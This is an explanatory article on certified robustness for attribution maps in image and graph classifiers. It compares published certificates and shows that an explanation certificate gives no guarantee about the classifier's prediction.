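# What a certified explanation is worth when the classifier is not certified

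## The question and the two kinds of certificate

A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and returns a class, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most of these classifiers are neural networks, and a doctor can't tell from a network's learned numbers why it classified a particular image as pneumonia. Engineers therefore often attach an explanation, which is a second image of the same size whose bright spots mark the pixels that counted most towards the decision. The doctor has some reason to take the diagnosis seriously if the bright spot lies over a cloudy patch of lung, and reason to doubt it if the spot lies in an empty corner.

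Changes to the X-ray that are too small to see can upset both outputs. For the explanation there is a remedy of sorts. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on small chest X-rays of 784 pixels each. They then proved, for a non-trivial share of the test pictures, that no change of up to 0.025 per pixel could push the explanation onto any of twenty patterns with all their weight near a corner. That proof covers the explanation only. A change that keeps the bright spot out of the corners might still turn "pneumonia" into "no pneumonia", and the proof would remain perfectly valid. (Wicker and colleagues do report provably stable predictions as well, but for handwritten digits.)

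How much assurance does such a proof give when the diagnosis has no proof of its own, and what would guarantee both? Under the usual measures of how far an explanation has moved, the proof alone gives no assurance about the diagnosis. Guaranteeing both takes either two proofs that hold for the same set of altered pictures, or a measure under which a flipped diagnosis always registers as a change in the explanation. Even then, the diagnosis may have been wrong to begin with, and the explanation may not reflect what the network computes.

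### Classifiers, small changes and attribution maps

The classifier f is a network that takes an input x, which for a picture is a list of pixel values. It computes a score S_c(x) for every class c and predicts the class f(x) with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second-highest, so the prediction can change only once the margin reaches zero.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier go wrong. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an attacker can usually make an ordinary image classifier mislabel a picture with a change too small for a person to see.

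A proof about small alterations requires a definition of small. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars denote a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255. For graphs, such as a molecule drawn as atoms and bonds, the distance is the number of edges that the attacker adds or deletes.

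Most of the explanations discussed here are attribution maps. An attribution map E(x) gives each input feature (pixel, edge, word) a number for its importance to the prediction. The gradient map uses |∂S_c/∂x_i|, which measures how fast the score of class c changes with pixel i. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from a neutral baseline, often a black picture, to x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in x and in the baseline. Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a coarse map of regions by summing the feature maps of the network's last convolutional layer, each multiplied by the weight that links it to the class. Grad-CAM, a related method, takes the weights from gradients. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, mention a map already in practical use, which highlights signs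 of retinal disease in photographs of the eye.

Some maps are complete, meaning their numbers add up to the class score, or to the difference between that score and the score at the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property, but the plain gradient map does not. Faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model computes, is a separate property. It is easy to confuse with stability, but a toy example in *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference. A network has one input, x, and outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For every x above 1, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient map gives the input no importance even though the output depends on nothing else. At x = 3 the map is also completely stable, because small changes to x do not change it.

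### What an attacker can change

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data, manipulated models and hidden backdoors as the most common attacks on systems that explain their predictions. The certificates discussed here concern changes to the input, which means adversarial examples. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a systematization of attacks on explanations, sorts attacks by whether they preserve the prediction, preserve the explanation or manipulate both. This distinction matters in practice because a person who sees the input, the class and the explanation side by side may notice when they do not fit together, as *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out.

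| | Explanation kept | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction kept** | No visible effect | Prediction-preserving attack: same diagnosis, different highlighted region |
| **Prediction flipped** | Explanation-preserving attack: new diagnosis, same highlighted region | Ordinary adversarial example: new diagnosis, different highlighted region |

Research on fragile explanations has concentrated on the prediction-preserving attack, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, express this as f(x) = f(x') but E(x) ≠ E(x'). The attack can do harm where people act on the explanation itself. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, describe a tool that highlights the part of a molecule that makes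 a known drug promising for a new disease. A manipulated highlight could lead users to a drug that does not work and has harmful side effects.

When an attack flips the prediction, the map often changes too, which can reveal the attack. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) shows ordinary adversarial images whose maps look nothing like those of the originals, making the attack easy to detect. Nielsen and colleagues require a good map to stay stable under harmless changes and to shift when an attack changes the decision, so a map that never changes fails the second requirement.

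Zhang and colleagues then show that an attacker can suppress the warning. Their attack searches the ball for an altered picture that minimizes a combined loss, ℓ_prd + λ·ℓ_int. The term ℓ_prd is small when the classifier returns the class the attacker wants, ℓ_int is small when the map resembles one the attacker has chosen, and λ sets the balance between them. Each step of the search changes every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves any pixel that has left the ball back inside. In tests that included skin cancer diagnosis, the attack worked against four major types of explanation method, producing misclassified pictures whose maps closely resembled those of the original pictures. It assumes complete access to both the classifier and the explanation method, though Zhang and colleagues argue that a substitute model could replace that access. They attribute the weakness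 to a gap between the classifier and the explanation method. The map accounts for only part of what the classifier does, and the attacker exploits the rest. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in classifiers of signals such as heart recordings, and concluded that a stable explanation is a misleading proxy for a robust decision.

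### Why researchers turned to proofs

The obvious defence against an attack is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples while the network is learning and add them to the training data. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues called this the most successful empirical defence of predictions to date, but warned that a failed attack on the trained network shows only that this particular attack failed. A stronger one may succeed, and stronger attacks did later break many published defences.

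Empirical defences for explanations have a similar but shorter record. Explanations are also harder to defend than a class label, because a map consists of thousands of numbers and nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Levine and colleagues observed that ordinary adversarial training, which helps with predictions, did not make the maps robust. Li and colleagues tried two empirical defences for explanations on graphs and found both ineffective against stronger attacks. Research on adversarial training continues, and *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) examines a version designed to counter attacks on explanations. But a proof can cover every point in a perturbation ball, which testing cannot do.

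### The two certificates as formulas

A prediction certificate at x is a proof that

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x') = f(x).

An explanation certificate at x is a proof that

for all x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε: D(E(x'), E(x)) ≤ δ,

where D measures how far apart two maps are and δ is the most change one is willing to tolerate. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the proof goes through. With an explanation certificate it depends on δ as well, since a looser tolerance generally buys a larger ball.

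What a certificate guarantees depends heavily on the choice of D. Wicker and colleagues use the mean squared difference between two maps. Levine and colleagues use top-k overlap, the share of the k most important features that the two maps have in common, so D would be one minus the overlap. They prefer ranks because the raw numbers in a map mean little and software nearly always rescales them for display. The X-ray result at the start of this section is slightly different, in that it bounds the map's distance from a list of unwanted targets. It does not use the original map, so a map could in principle shift a long way across the picture without violating the guarantee.

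Both formulas apply to one input at a time, so a new patient's X-ray needs a new calculation. A claim such as "60 per cent certified" means that the proof succeeded for 60 per cent of the test inputs. The formula for predictions also doesn't include the true label, so a classifier that labels every picture in the ball healthy satisfies it even if the patient is ill.

The explanation certificate does not require f(x') = f(x). E(x') is usually the map for whichever class the classifier predicts at x', so the formula may compare the map for "pneumonia" at x with the map for "no pneumonia" at x'. If the two maps look alike, the certificate still holds. In terms of the table, an explanation certificate with a small enough δ rules out the right-hand column, which contains prediction-preserving attacks and the ordinary adversarial examples that a changed map would have exposed. It does not rule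 out explanation-preserving attacks. A prediction certificate rules out the bottom row, but an attacker can still change the map while the class stays fixed.

A joint certificate is a proof that both formulas hold over the same perturbation ball. It leaves only the cell in which neither the prediction nor the explanation visibly changes. Li and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a robust system and regard a robust explanation without a correct classification as meaningless. Two separate certificates amount to a joint one only if they concern the same classifier, the map explains that classifier, and both radii are measured with the same kind of distance. The joint radius is then the smaller of the two.

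### How one proves such a thing

The ball contains too many points x' to check one by one. Exact methods determine whether an attack within the radius exists for a given network, but according to Cohen and colleagues, they had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations by 2019. Practical certificates therefore rely on more indirect arguments.

Randomized smoothing runs a function on many noisy copies of an input and aggregates the outputs. For classification, the function can be any trained network, and the noise added to the input x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed model g returns the class that the network outputs most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if class A comes up with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) from x, where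 Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is about 0.64, and with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it grows to about 1.16. The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of x and of a nearby input x' have heavily overlapping distributions, which limits how much the class probabilities can change. In the worst case, where the class boundary is straight and at right angles to the shift from x to x', the probability of A falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖x' − x‖/σ).

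The guarantee applies only to g, so anyone who wants it has to use the smoothed prediction. The base model may be as fragile as before. The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph and left a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate. The method works for any function being smoothed, so it can also be applied to explanations. Levine and colleagues average an explanation map over the noisy copies and prove that, if the averaged scores of two pixels differ by enough, no attack within the radius can reverse their order.

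Voting over parts of the input uses counting instead of noise. The method divides the input so that an attacker with a limited budget can alter only a limited number of parts, has the classifier judge each part separately, and takes the majority vote. In the graph system of Li and colleagues, a change to M edges alters at most M of the smaller graphs on which the classifier votes. Suppose that the winning class has 40 votes and the runner-up 25. Corrupting one part can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After seven corruptions the count is 33 to 32, and the eighth can flip the result. The guarantee is deterministic, with no sampling error to allow for, and votes for important edges can be counted in the same way. The drawback is that each vote is based on only a fragment of the input. Li and colleagues found that plain non-overlapping fragments of a graph are too sparse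 for an explanation method to pick out the edges that matter, so they needed a more sophisticated way to build the parts.

Bound propagation replaces every pixel with the interval of values it can take inside the ball, then computes, layer by layer, an interval that is certain to contain each neuron's value. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2a − 3b), with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, must return something between 0 and 1. The last layer yields an interval for each class score, and the prediction is certified if the lower bound for the predicted class is above the upper bound for every other class. Wicker and colleagues extend the method to the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, and obtain an interval for every entry of the gradient map with about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network. This certificate holds for the network itself and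 involves no chance. However, the intervals ignore how neurons depend on one another, so they widen with depth and can end up too wide to prove anything. In the medical experiments of Wicker and colleagues, only networks specially trained to keep the intervals narrow received non-trivial certificates, and this training reduced accuracy on the chest X-rays by 3 per cent. The researchers also attacked the explanations of an X-ray network with standard training, which withstood the attacks impressively well, but they could not certify anything about it. Neither the attacks nor the bounds can establish whether that network is robust or whether a better attack would succeed.

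## What published explanation certificates guarantee

Interval bounds tend to become too wide to be useful on networks with ordinary training, so most published explanation certificates apply randomized smoothing to the explanation map. Randomized smoothing also works on full-sized photographs.

The proof's value to the doctor with the X-ray depends on which function the proof covers, which class the map explains after the image changes, how the proof measures change, and whether it covers the predicted class. Papers differ on these points, and some leave the explained class unclear.

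### Counting the pixels that stay on top

Levine and colleagues started from a gradient map, taking the absolute gradient of the largest class score and rescaling it so that every entry lay between 0 and 1. They averaged this map over copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a technique called SmoothGrad. Write m_i for the i-th largest value in the averaged map at x, and ρ for the ℓ2 size of the attack. They proved that if

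Φ(Φ⁻¹(m_i) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ m_(2K−i),

then at least i of the K most important pixels at x stay among the K most important for every picture within a distance ρ.

The left-hand side comes from the bell-curve argument that Cohen and colleagues used for class probabilities. That argument applies to any average of numbers between 0 and 1, and it shows that a change of size ρ can shift Φ⁻¹ of the average by at most ρ/σ. The shift counts twice because an attacker may lower one pixel while raising another. The index 2K − i comes from counting. Take K = 100 and i = 80, and suppose that fewer than 80 of the original top 100 pixels stayed in the top 100 after an attack. Then at least one of the original top 80 dropped out, and at least 21 new pixels came in, one of which must originally have ranked 121st or lower. That pixel would have to overtake one from the original top 80, which is impossible if the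 inequality holds between the 80th value and the 120th.

At first the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The certificate has to allow for sampling error, and the SmoothGrad paper had suggested only 50 noisy copies. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, the allowance is then 0.395 on each average, so two pixels would need averages at least 0.79 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies the allowance fell to 0.031, but the bounds were still unsatisfactory. Levine and colleagues therefore changed each noisy map before averaging, setting the largest entries, a fixed share of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average then became the proportion of noisy copies on which it ranked near the top, and the gaps between pixels became wide enough to certify.

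The resulting certificates on ImageNet were no longer trivial for K equal to a fifth of the entries and ρ = 0.03. This ρ allows only a small attack, enough to change one colour value of one pixel by about 8 brightness steps out of 255. As always with smoothing, the guarantee covers the averaged map, not the ordinary one.

The predicted class does not appear in the theorem. Levine and colleagues wanted to stop an attack that changes the explanation without changing the class, and ordinary adversarial training had helped little against it. Under attack, a handwritten-digit classifier with this training kept 58.5 per cent of its most important pixels, compared with 57.3 per cent for a classifier without it.

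Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, kept the top-k overlap as their measure and replaced the bell-curve argument. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_(z∼Q)[(P(z)/Q(z))^α], for α > 1.

The Rényi divergence between P and Q is zero when the distributions are the same, and a larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. Researchers in differential privacy use it to limit how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Here it limits how much a published map can depend on a small change to the picture. Adding noise to x and to x' produces two distributions of noisy pictures, and the divergence between them can be bounded. Running the same explanation method on both cannot increase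 that divergence, so the averaged maps must be similar too. If the map's scores for important and unimportant pixels differ enough, this similarity implies a minimum top-k overlap.

Liu and colleagues' argument also works for other kinds of noise, and therefore for other kinds of distance, whereas Levine and colleagues could certify only against ℓ2 attacks. Liu and colleagues draw noise from a family with density proportional to exp(−|z/s|^b), where s sets the width. The Gaussian has b = 2, and larger values of b suit attacks measured in higher norms, including ℓ∞. A defender who knows nothing about the attack sets b to roughly the logarithm of the number of pixel values, or about 12 for a standard ImageNet picture. Liu and colleagues also give the pixels in each noisy map points by rank, using any decreasing list of points. Levine and colleagues' binarized map is in effect the special case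 with equal points for the top ranks and none for the others.

Liu and colleagues report that, in experiments, their method's top-k pixels are about 10 per cent more robust than the earlier method's, and twice as robust when there is only enough computing power for a few noisy copies. Like their predecessors, they prove nothing about the classifier's prediction.

### Angles and average gaps

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, chose a different measure. The cosine similarity of two maps is 1 when they differ only in overall brightness and 0 when they are at right angles. Their smoothed map h(x) is the average of the ordinary map over all points within a distance r of x. If x' is close to x, the two averaging balls overlap, and the shared region contributes equally to both averages. Suppose the ordinary map never has a length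 greater than M. Then h(x') and h(x) differ by at most A = M·V_U/V_S, where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. From this they conclude that

cos(h(x), h(x')) ≥ ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + A²).

The bound A is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the formula assumes that the worst change to the map is at right angles to it. A change that also points partly backwards can turn the map further. A one-pixel image shows the problem. Suppose the class score rises with slope 1 up to a peak and then falls with slope −1, and x and x' lie 0.25 to the left and right of the peak. With r = 1, the averaged slope is 0.25 at x and −0.25 at x'. M is 1 and A is 0.5, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45 on the cosine similarity. The actual similarity is −1, because the two maps point in opposite directions.

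The correct worst case is √(1 − A²/‖h(x)‖²) when A is smaller than ‖h(x)‖. When A is larger, the change could reverse the map, and the argument gives no guarantee. A formula value of 0.9 therefore guarantees only about 0.87, and a value below 0.71 guarantees nothing. The bounds that Wang and Kong report for attacks of a given size run from 0.30 to 0.64 on handwritten digits and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet, all below that threshold. They attacked 200,000 digit images for each setting, and the similarity never fell below the formula's value. This is decent evidence about the attacks they tried, but a certificate is supposed to cover every attack of the given size.

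Even a valid bound on distance or angle may miss what a person sees in a map. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, compare two altered maps of the same picture. The one closer to the original in ordinary distance shares only 36 per cent of its top 50 pixels with it, while the more distant one shares 92 per cent. They therefore define ranking thickness, which is the probability that pixel i stays more important than pixel j as the picture moves along a straight line from x to a randomly altered x'. Because this probability is awkward to optimize, they replace it with the average gap Θ between the two importance scores, and give the bounds

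I_i(x) − I_j(x) − (ε/2)·‖H_i(x) − H_j(x)‖ ≤ Θ ≤ I_i(x) − I_j(x) + ε(L_i + L_j).

I_i is the importance of pixel i, H_i describes how fast that importance changes with the picture, and L_i is the largest such rate in the ball. The lower bound is large when the pixels start far apart in importance and their importance changes slowly. Chen and colleagues therefore train networks to have top pixels that are harder to dislodge by adding a reward for wide gaps and a penalty for fast change to the usual training objective. This takes much less computation than generating attacks at every step.

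This is useful for training, but it isn't an explanation certificate that covers every x' in the ball. The average can be high even if the order is reversed at some points. For example, a gap of 1 at nine points in ten and −0.5 at the tenth averages 0.85. The lower bound also uses only the rates of change at x, so strictly it requires those rates to stay roughly constant over the whole ball.

### A guarantee for each pixel

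The earlier certificates each give one number per picture, which a few unstable pixels can lower. The doctor can't tell from an overlap of 80 per cent which pixels belong to the safe 80 per cent. Anani and colleagues made this objection, and their alternative gives a separate guarantee for each pixel and works with any attribution method.

They borrow the idea from segmentation, the task in which a network labels every pixel of a photograph as road, car, sky and so on. Here there are only two labels. On each noisy copy of the picture, the attribution method produces a map, and the K per cent of pixels with the highest values get the label 1, for "important". The others get 0. A pixel that receives the label 1 with a probability above a threshold τ counts as certified important, and one that receives 0 with a probability above τ counts as certified unimportant. For the remaining pixels the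 method abstains and colours them grey. The certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

In most of the experiments, σ is 0.15 and τ is 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, R is about 0.101, which the paper rounds to 0.10. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change this size could alter one colour value by a tenth of its range. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, it would change each by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

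The formula follows from the same bell-curve argument as before. A pixel that has its label on just over 75 per cent of the noisy copies of x can fall to 50 per cent at a distance R, but no sooner, so its majority label cannot change inside that radius. The method's output still can, because halfway to the radius the share may already be down to 63 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the method would then abstain. The theorem in the paper is therefore slightly too strong, since it states that the method returns the same output for the pixel at x' as at x. An attacker within the radius can turn certified pixels grey, but cannot make an important pixel unimportant or the reverse.

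Anani and colleagues estimate the shares from n = 100 noisy copies per picture and allow an error probability of α = 0.001. For a single pixel, about 89 of the 100 copies must agree to give 99.9 per cent confidence that the true share exceeds 75 per cent, and correcting for thousands of pixels at once raises that number. The small sample also explains why no method had any certified pixels left when they raised τ to 0.95. A pixel with a true share of exactly 95 per cent would get 100 matching labels out of 100 with a probability of about 0.006, which is more than 0.001, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough to certify a pixel.

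The experiments cover 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The researchers drew 100 pictures at random from those that two of the networks classified with high confidence, and said they used so few because sampling takes a lot of computation. One method, RISE, hides random parts of the picture with masks and records how the class score changes. It uses 6,000 masks per map, so mapping 100 noisy copies of a picture takes 600,000 runs of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer.

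Anani and colleagues compare the methods on three measures:

- the share of pixels that are certified, whether as important or as unimportant
- localization, for which they put four pictures of different classes in a grid and count how many of the certified important pixels fall in the right one
- faithfulness, for which they delete the certified important pixels and watch how far the network's confidence drops

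RISE and LRP offered the best balance of the three. For pixel-level maps, RISE had the largest certified share and LRP the second largest, while the other methods based on backward passes, including integrated gradients, had almost none. RISE and LRP also put nearly all their certified important pixels in the right picture when K was 10 per cent, and deleting those pixels reduced confidence most steeply. Maps computed at the network's last spatial layer are coarser and were generally more stable, but two gradient methods with high certified shares there localized no better than chance.

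The certified share is an imperfect measure of robustness. When K is small, most pixels are unimportant on nearly every noisy copy, so a map can have a high share without a single certified bright spot. The choice of pictures also limits the results. A slight change to a picture is presumably less likely to change the diagnosis when the network is very confident, so these results are less informative about borderline cases, where an attacker has the best chance of flipping the diagnosis.

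### Which class the certified map explains

If the classifier's prediction flips from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", a certificate may cover either the recomputed map for "pneumonia" or the map for "no pneumonia". The doctor would normally see only the map for "no pneumonia".

Levine and colleagues define their map as the gradient of the largest class score, so it explains whichever class the network predicts. Their certificate therefore covers the map shown, even if the prediction has changed. The map for each noisy copy of the input likewise explains the prediction for that copy. If the network predicts "pneumonia" on 80 of 100 copies and "no pneumonia" on the other 20, the averaged map mixes explanations for both.

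Liu and colleagues compare the map g(x, C) with g(x', C), keeping the class C fixed because they assume the attack doesn't change the predicted label. In their motivating example, a doctor receives the correct type of skin lesion with the wrong region highlighted, and wastes time treating that region. The theorem still holds if the label flips, but it then applies to the map for the old class, which a system that explains its current prediction wouldn't show. Chen and colleagues also fix the class to the predicted one, and they explicitly require the attacker to leave the prediction unchanged. Wang and Kong write only g(x) and don't specify a class.

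Anani and colleagues motivate their method with attacks that preserve the prediction, but their theorem holds for every change smaller than R, whether or not the predicted class changes. This is because the proof treats the binarized map as a black box and would work equally well for a function unrelated to a classifier. Neither the paper nor its appendix specifies whether the explained class stays fixed across the noisy copies or follows the network's prediction on each one. The certificate is valid in both cases, but if the prediction flips, the certified map may be for the original class or the new one.

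Researchers who consider only attacks that preserve the prediction can reasonably leave the prediction out of the certificate. A real attacker may also change the prediction, though, and a user cannot tell from the certificate whether this has happened.

### When the dataset changes instead of the picture

A certificate can also protect an explanation against changes to the examples used to produce it, rather than changes to the input. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. To find the circuit for "crocodile", researchers collect crocodile pictures and run an algorithm that picks out the neurons or connections that matter for them. But swapping a few pictures for equally good ones can produce a different circuit.

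Their remedy is smoothing over the dataset. They delete each picture with probability p_del, run the discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A neuron that the algorithm includes in more than a share τ of the runs is certified in, one that it leaves out in more than a share τ is certified out, and the method abstains on the rest. The radius is a number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one picture:

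r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

With the default settings for vision, p_del = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17 before rounding down, so r = 1. Larger datasets tolerate more deletion, and the paper reports radii of up to 59.

Abstention causes the same difficulty here as it does for pixels, but the result is more serious. The paper claims that the certified circuit stays unchanged under up to r edits. Suppose the algorithm always includes a certain neuron unless one misleading picture is present. If the dataset lacks that picture, the neuron appears in every run and is certified as part of the circuit. Adding the picture is a single edit. The random deletions remove it only 60 per cent of the time, so the neuron's share drops to 60 per cent. The neuron keeps its majority, which is what the formula for r actually protects. But its share is below the required 95 per cent, so the method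 abstains, which removes the neuron from the circuit.

On ImageNet, the best certified circuits reached 95 per cent accuracy with 34 per cent of the network's components, while ordinary circuits reached 83 per cent with 70 per cent of the components. The theorem doesn't cover these measured accuracies. Each circuit is also scored only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent.

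This certificate guarantees something different from the pixel certificates. It could reassure an engineer that the circuit for "pneumonia" doesn't depend on one odd picture in the collection, but it places no limit on what happens when someone alters the patient's X-ray. *Certified Circuits* cites a method by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that certifies a fixed circuit against small changes to the input, but that method relies on exact verification and so far works only for small models.

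### The four answers side by side

In the table, x' is the altered picture.

| Certificate | Function covered | Class explained at x' | Measure of change | Proof about the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Binarized gradient map, averaged over Gaussian noise | The class with the highest score at x' | Top-k overlap | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Rank-scored map, averaged over noise suited to the attack | The original class | Top-k overlap | None; assumes that the class stays the same |
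| Wang and Kong | Map averaged over a ball | Not specified | Cosine similarity, with a flawed bound | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Gradient map of the network itself | The original class | Average gap between pairs of pixels | None; requires that the class stays the same |
| Anani and colleagues | Majority label of each pixel over Gaussian noise | Not specified | Switch between important and unimportant | None |
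| *Certified Circuits* | Majority vote on each component over random parts of a dataset | Does not apply, as the dataset changes and not the picture | Switch between in and out of the circuit | None |

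## What remains of the guarantee when the prediction can flip

None of these six certificates includes a proof about the prediction, and the predicted class can change even when the map meant to explain it can't. Two small functions are enough to show this, and to show that a fixed class doesn't require a fixed map.

### Two functions that keep the certificates apart

Take a classifier with two input features and the score

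s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂.

The classifier predicts "pneumonia" when s is positive and "no pneumonia" when s is negative, so −s serves as the score for "no pneumonia". At x = (0.1, 0.05), s is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the prediction is "pneumonia". The gradient map is (3, 4) at every point. It stays the same when the prediction flips, because the map uses absolute values and the gradient of −s is (−3, −4). An explanation certificate therefore holds with tolerance δ = 0 and an infinite certified radius.

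The prediction is far less secure. An attacker who moves x directly against the gradient lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The score reaches zero after a distance of 0.5/5 = 0.1, at the point (0.04, −0.03), and any further step in that direction flips the prediction.

Randomized smoothing makes no difference here. Every noisy copy of x has the map (3, 4), so the average is (3, 4) too. The classifier labels a noisy copy "pneumonia" with probability Φ(0.1/σ), and from this the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a prediction radius of exactly 0.1 at any noise level. The pixel certificate of Anani and colleagues is also granted, since x₂ outranks x₁ on every copy. With their usual settings, its radius is 0.101, just past the point where the diagnosis flips.

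For the reverse case, take a single input and the score

s(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x).

This score stays between 0.99 and 1.01. It is always positive, so the class never flips and the prediction certificate has an infinite radius. But the derivative is 10 cos(1000x), which is 10 at x = 0 and −10 at x = π/1000, about 0.003 away. A user who tolerates a change of 5 in the map gets an explanation certificate with a radius of only 0.001. Taking absolute values doesn't make the map stable, because it still drops from 10 to 0 within 0.0016.

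Comparing ranks doesn't solve the problem either, because the ranking can reverse between two nearby points. If the score has a second input with the same ripple, so that s(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), then only x₁ has any importance at (0, 0.00157), and only x₂ has any at (0.00157, 0), about 0.002 away.

Smoothing does steady a map that the ripple made unstable. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 covers several waves at once, so the averaged map hardly varies from place to place. But in the linear example, smoothing leaves the decision boundary as close to x as it was before.

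The patterns in these two artificial functions also occur in common networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces, and each class score is linear on each piece. Inside a piece the gradient is constant, as in the linear example, so if the boundary between two classes runs through the piece, an attacker can cross it without changing the map for the original class. At the edge of a piece the gradient jumps but the score does not, as in a sharp-cornered version of the ripple. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, uses these jumps to explain why a tiny change to the input can transform a gradient-based map while barely changing the prediction. It also describes the possible change in the map as arbitrarily large, but the gradient map of any one network has a largest jump, because a network with finitely many pieces has finitely many gradients.

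### The charge that such explanations are meaningless

Li and colleagues, whose own certificate covers prediction and explanation together, argue that a robust explanation is meaningless without a correct classification, because an attacker may flip the prediction. Even an unchanged explanation is then useless, since it explains a wrong answer.

They support this with an experiment on one graph from each of five datasets for which the true explanation is known. In three datasets, the true explanation is a shape that decides the graph's class, such as a house made of a few nodes. In the other two, it is a chemical structure, such as a benzene ring. For each graph, they show the true explanation, the one that the explanation method PGExplainer gives when the classifier is right, and the one it gives after a change of two edges makes the classifier wrong. After the change, PGExplainer's explanation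 differs drastically from the true one.

The argument concerns an explanation that stays the same while the prediction goes wrong. In this experiment both go wrong together, so it is evidence for something else. If explanations always changed that much when a classifier made a mistake, a certificate with a tight tolerance would rule out the mistakes as well. A fragile prediction could then never have a robust explanation, and there would be no need to argue that such an explanation is meaningless. Five examples can't establish that rule, and Li and colleagues describe the attack only as one that deceives the classifier, without mentioning any attempt to preserve the explanation. The experiment is best read as showing that an attack on the class alone tends to change the explanation too.

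The argument is sound for some readers of an explanation and too strong for others. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* points out that people consult explanations for different purposes. A loan applicant wants to know the reasons for one decision, and an analyst wants to know whether the model is biased against a social group. A developer may want to find out why the model misclassified certain inputs, and so needs explanations of wrong predictions.

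An unchanged map can still be correct when the prediction flips. In the linear example, the map (3, 4) describes the score correctly on both sides of the boundary, because x₂ counts for more than x₁ in both answers. But the map doesn't show which side of the boundary the input is on. A doctor needs to know that, though a developer studying the network's general behavior may not.

Li and colleagues speak of a correct classification, but their formal definition, like any prediction certificate, requires only an unchanged one.

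### The reply from a narrower attack

One answer to this charge is that the stand-alone certificates are meant to stop only attacks that preserve the prediction, so the case that worries Li and colleagues is outside their scope.

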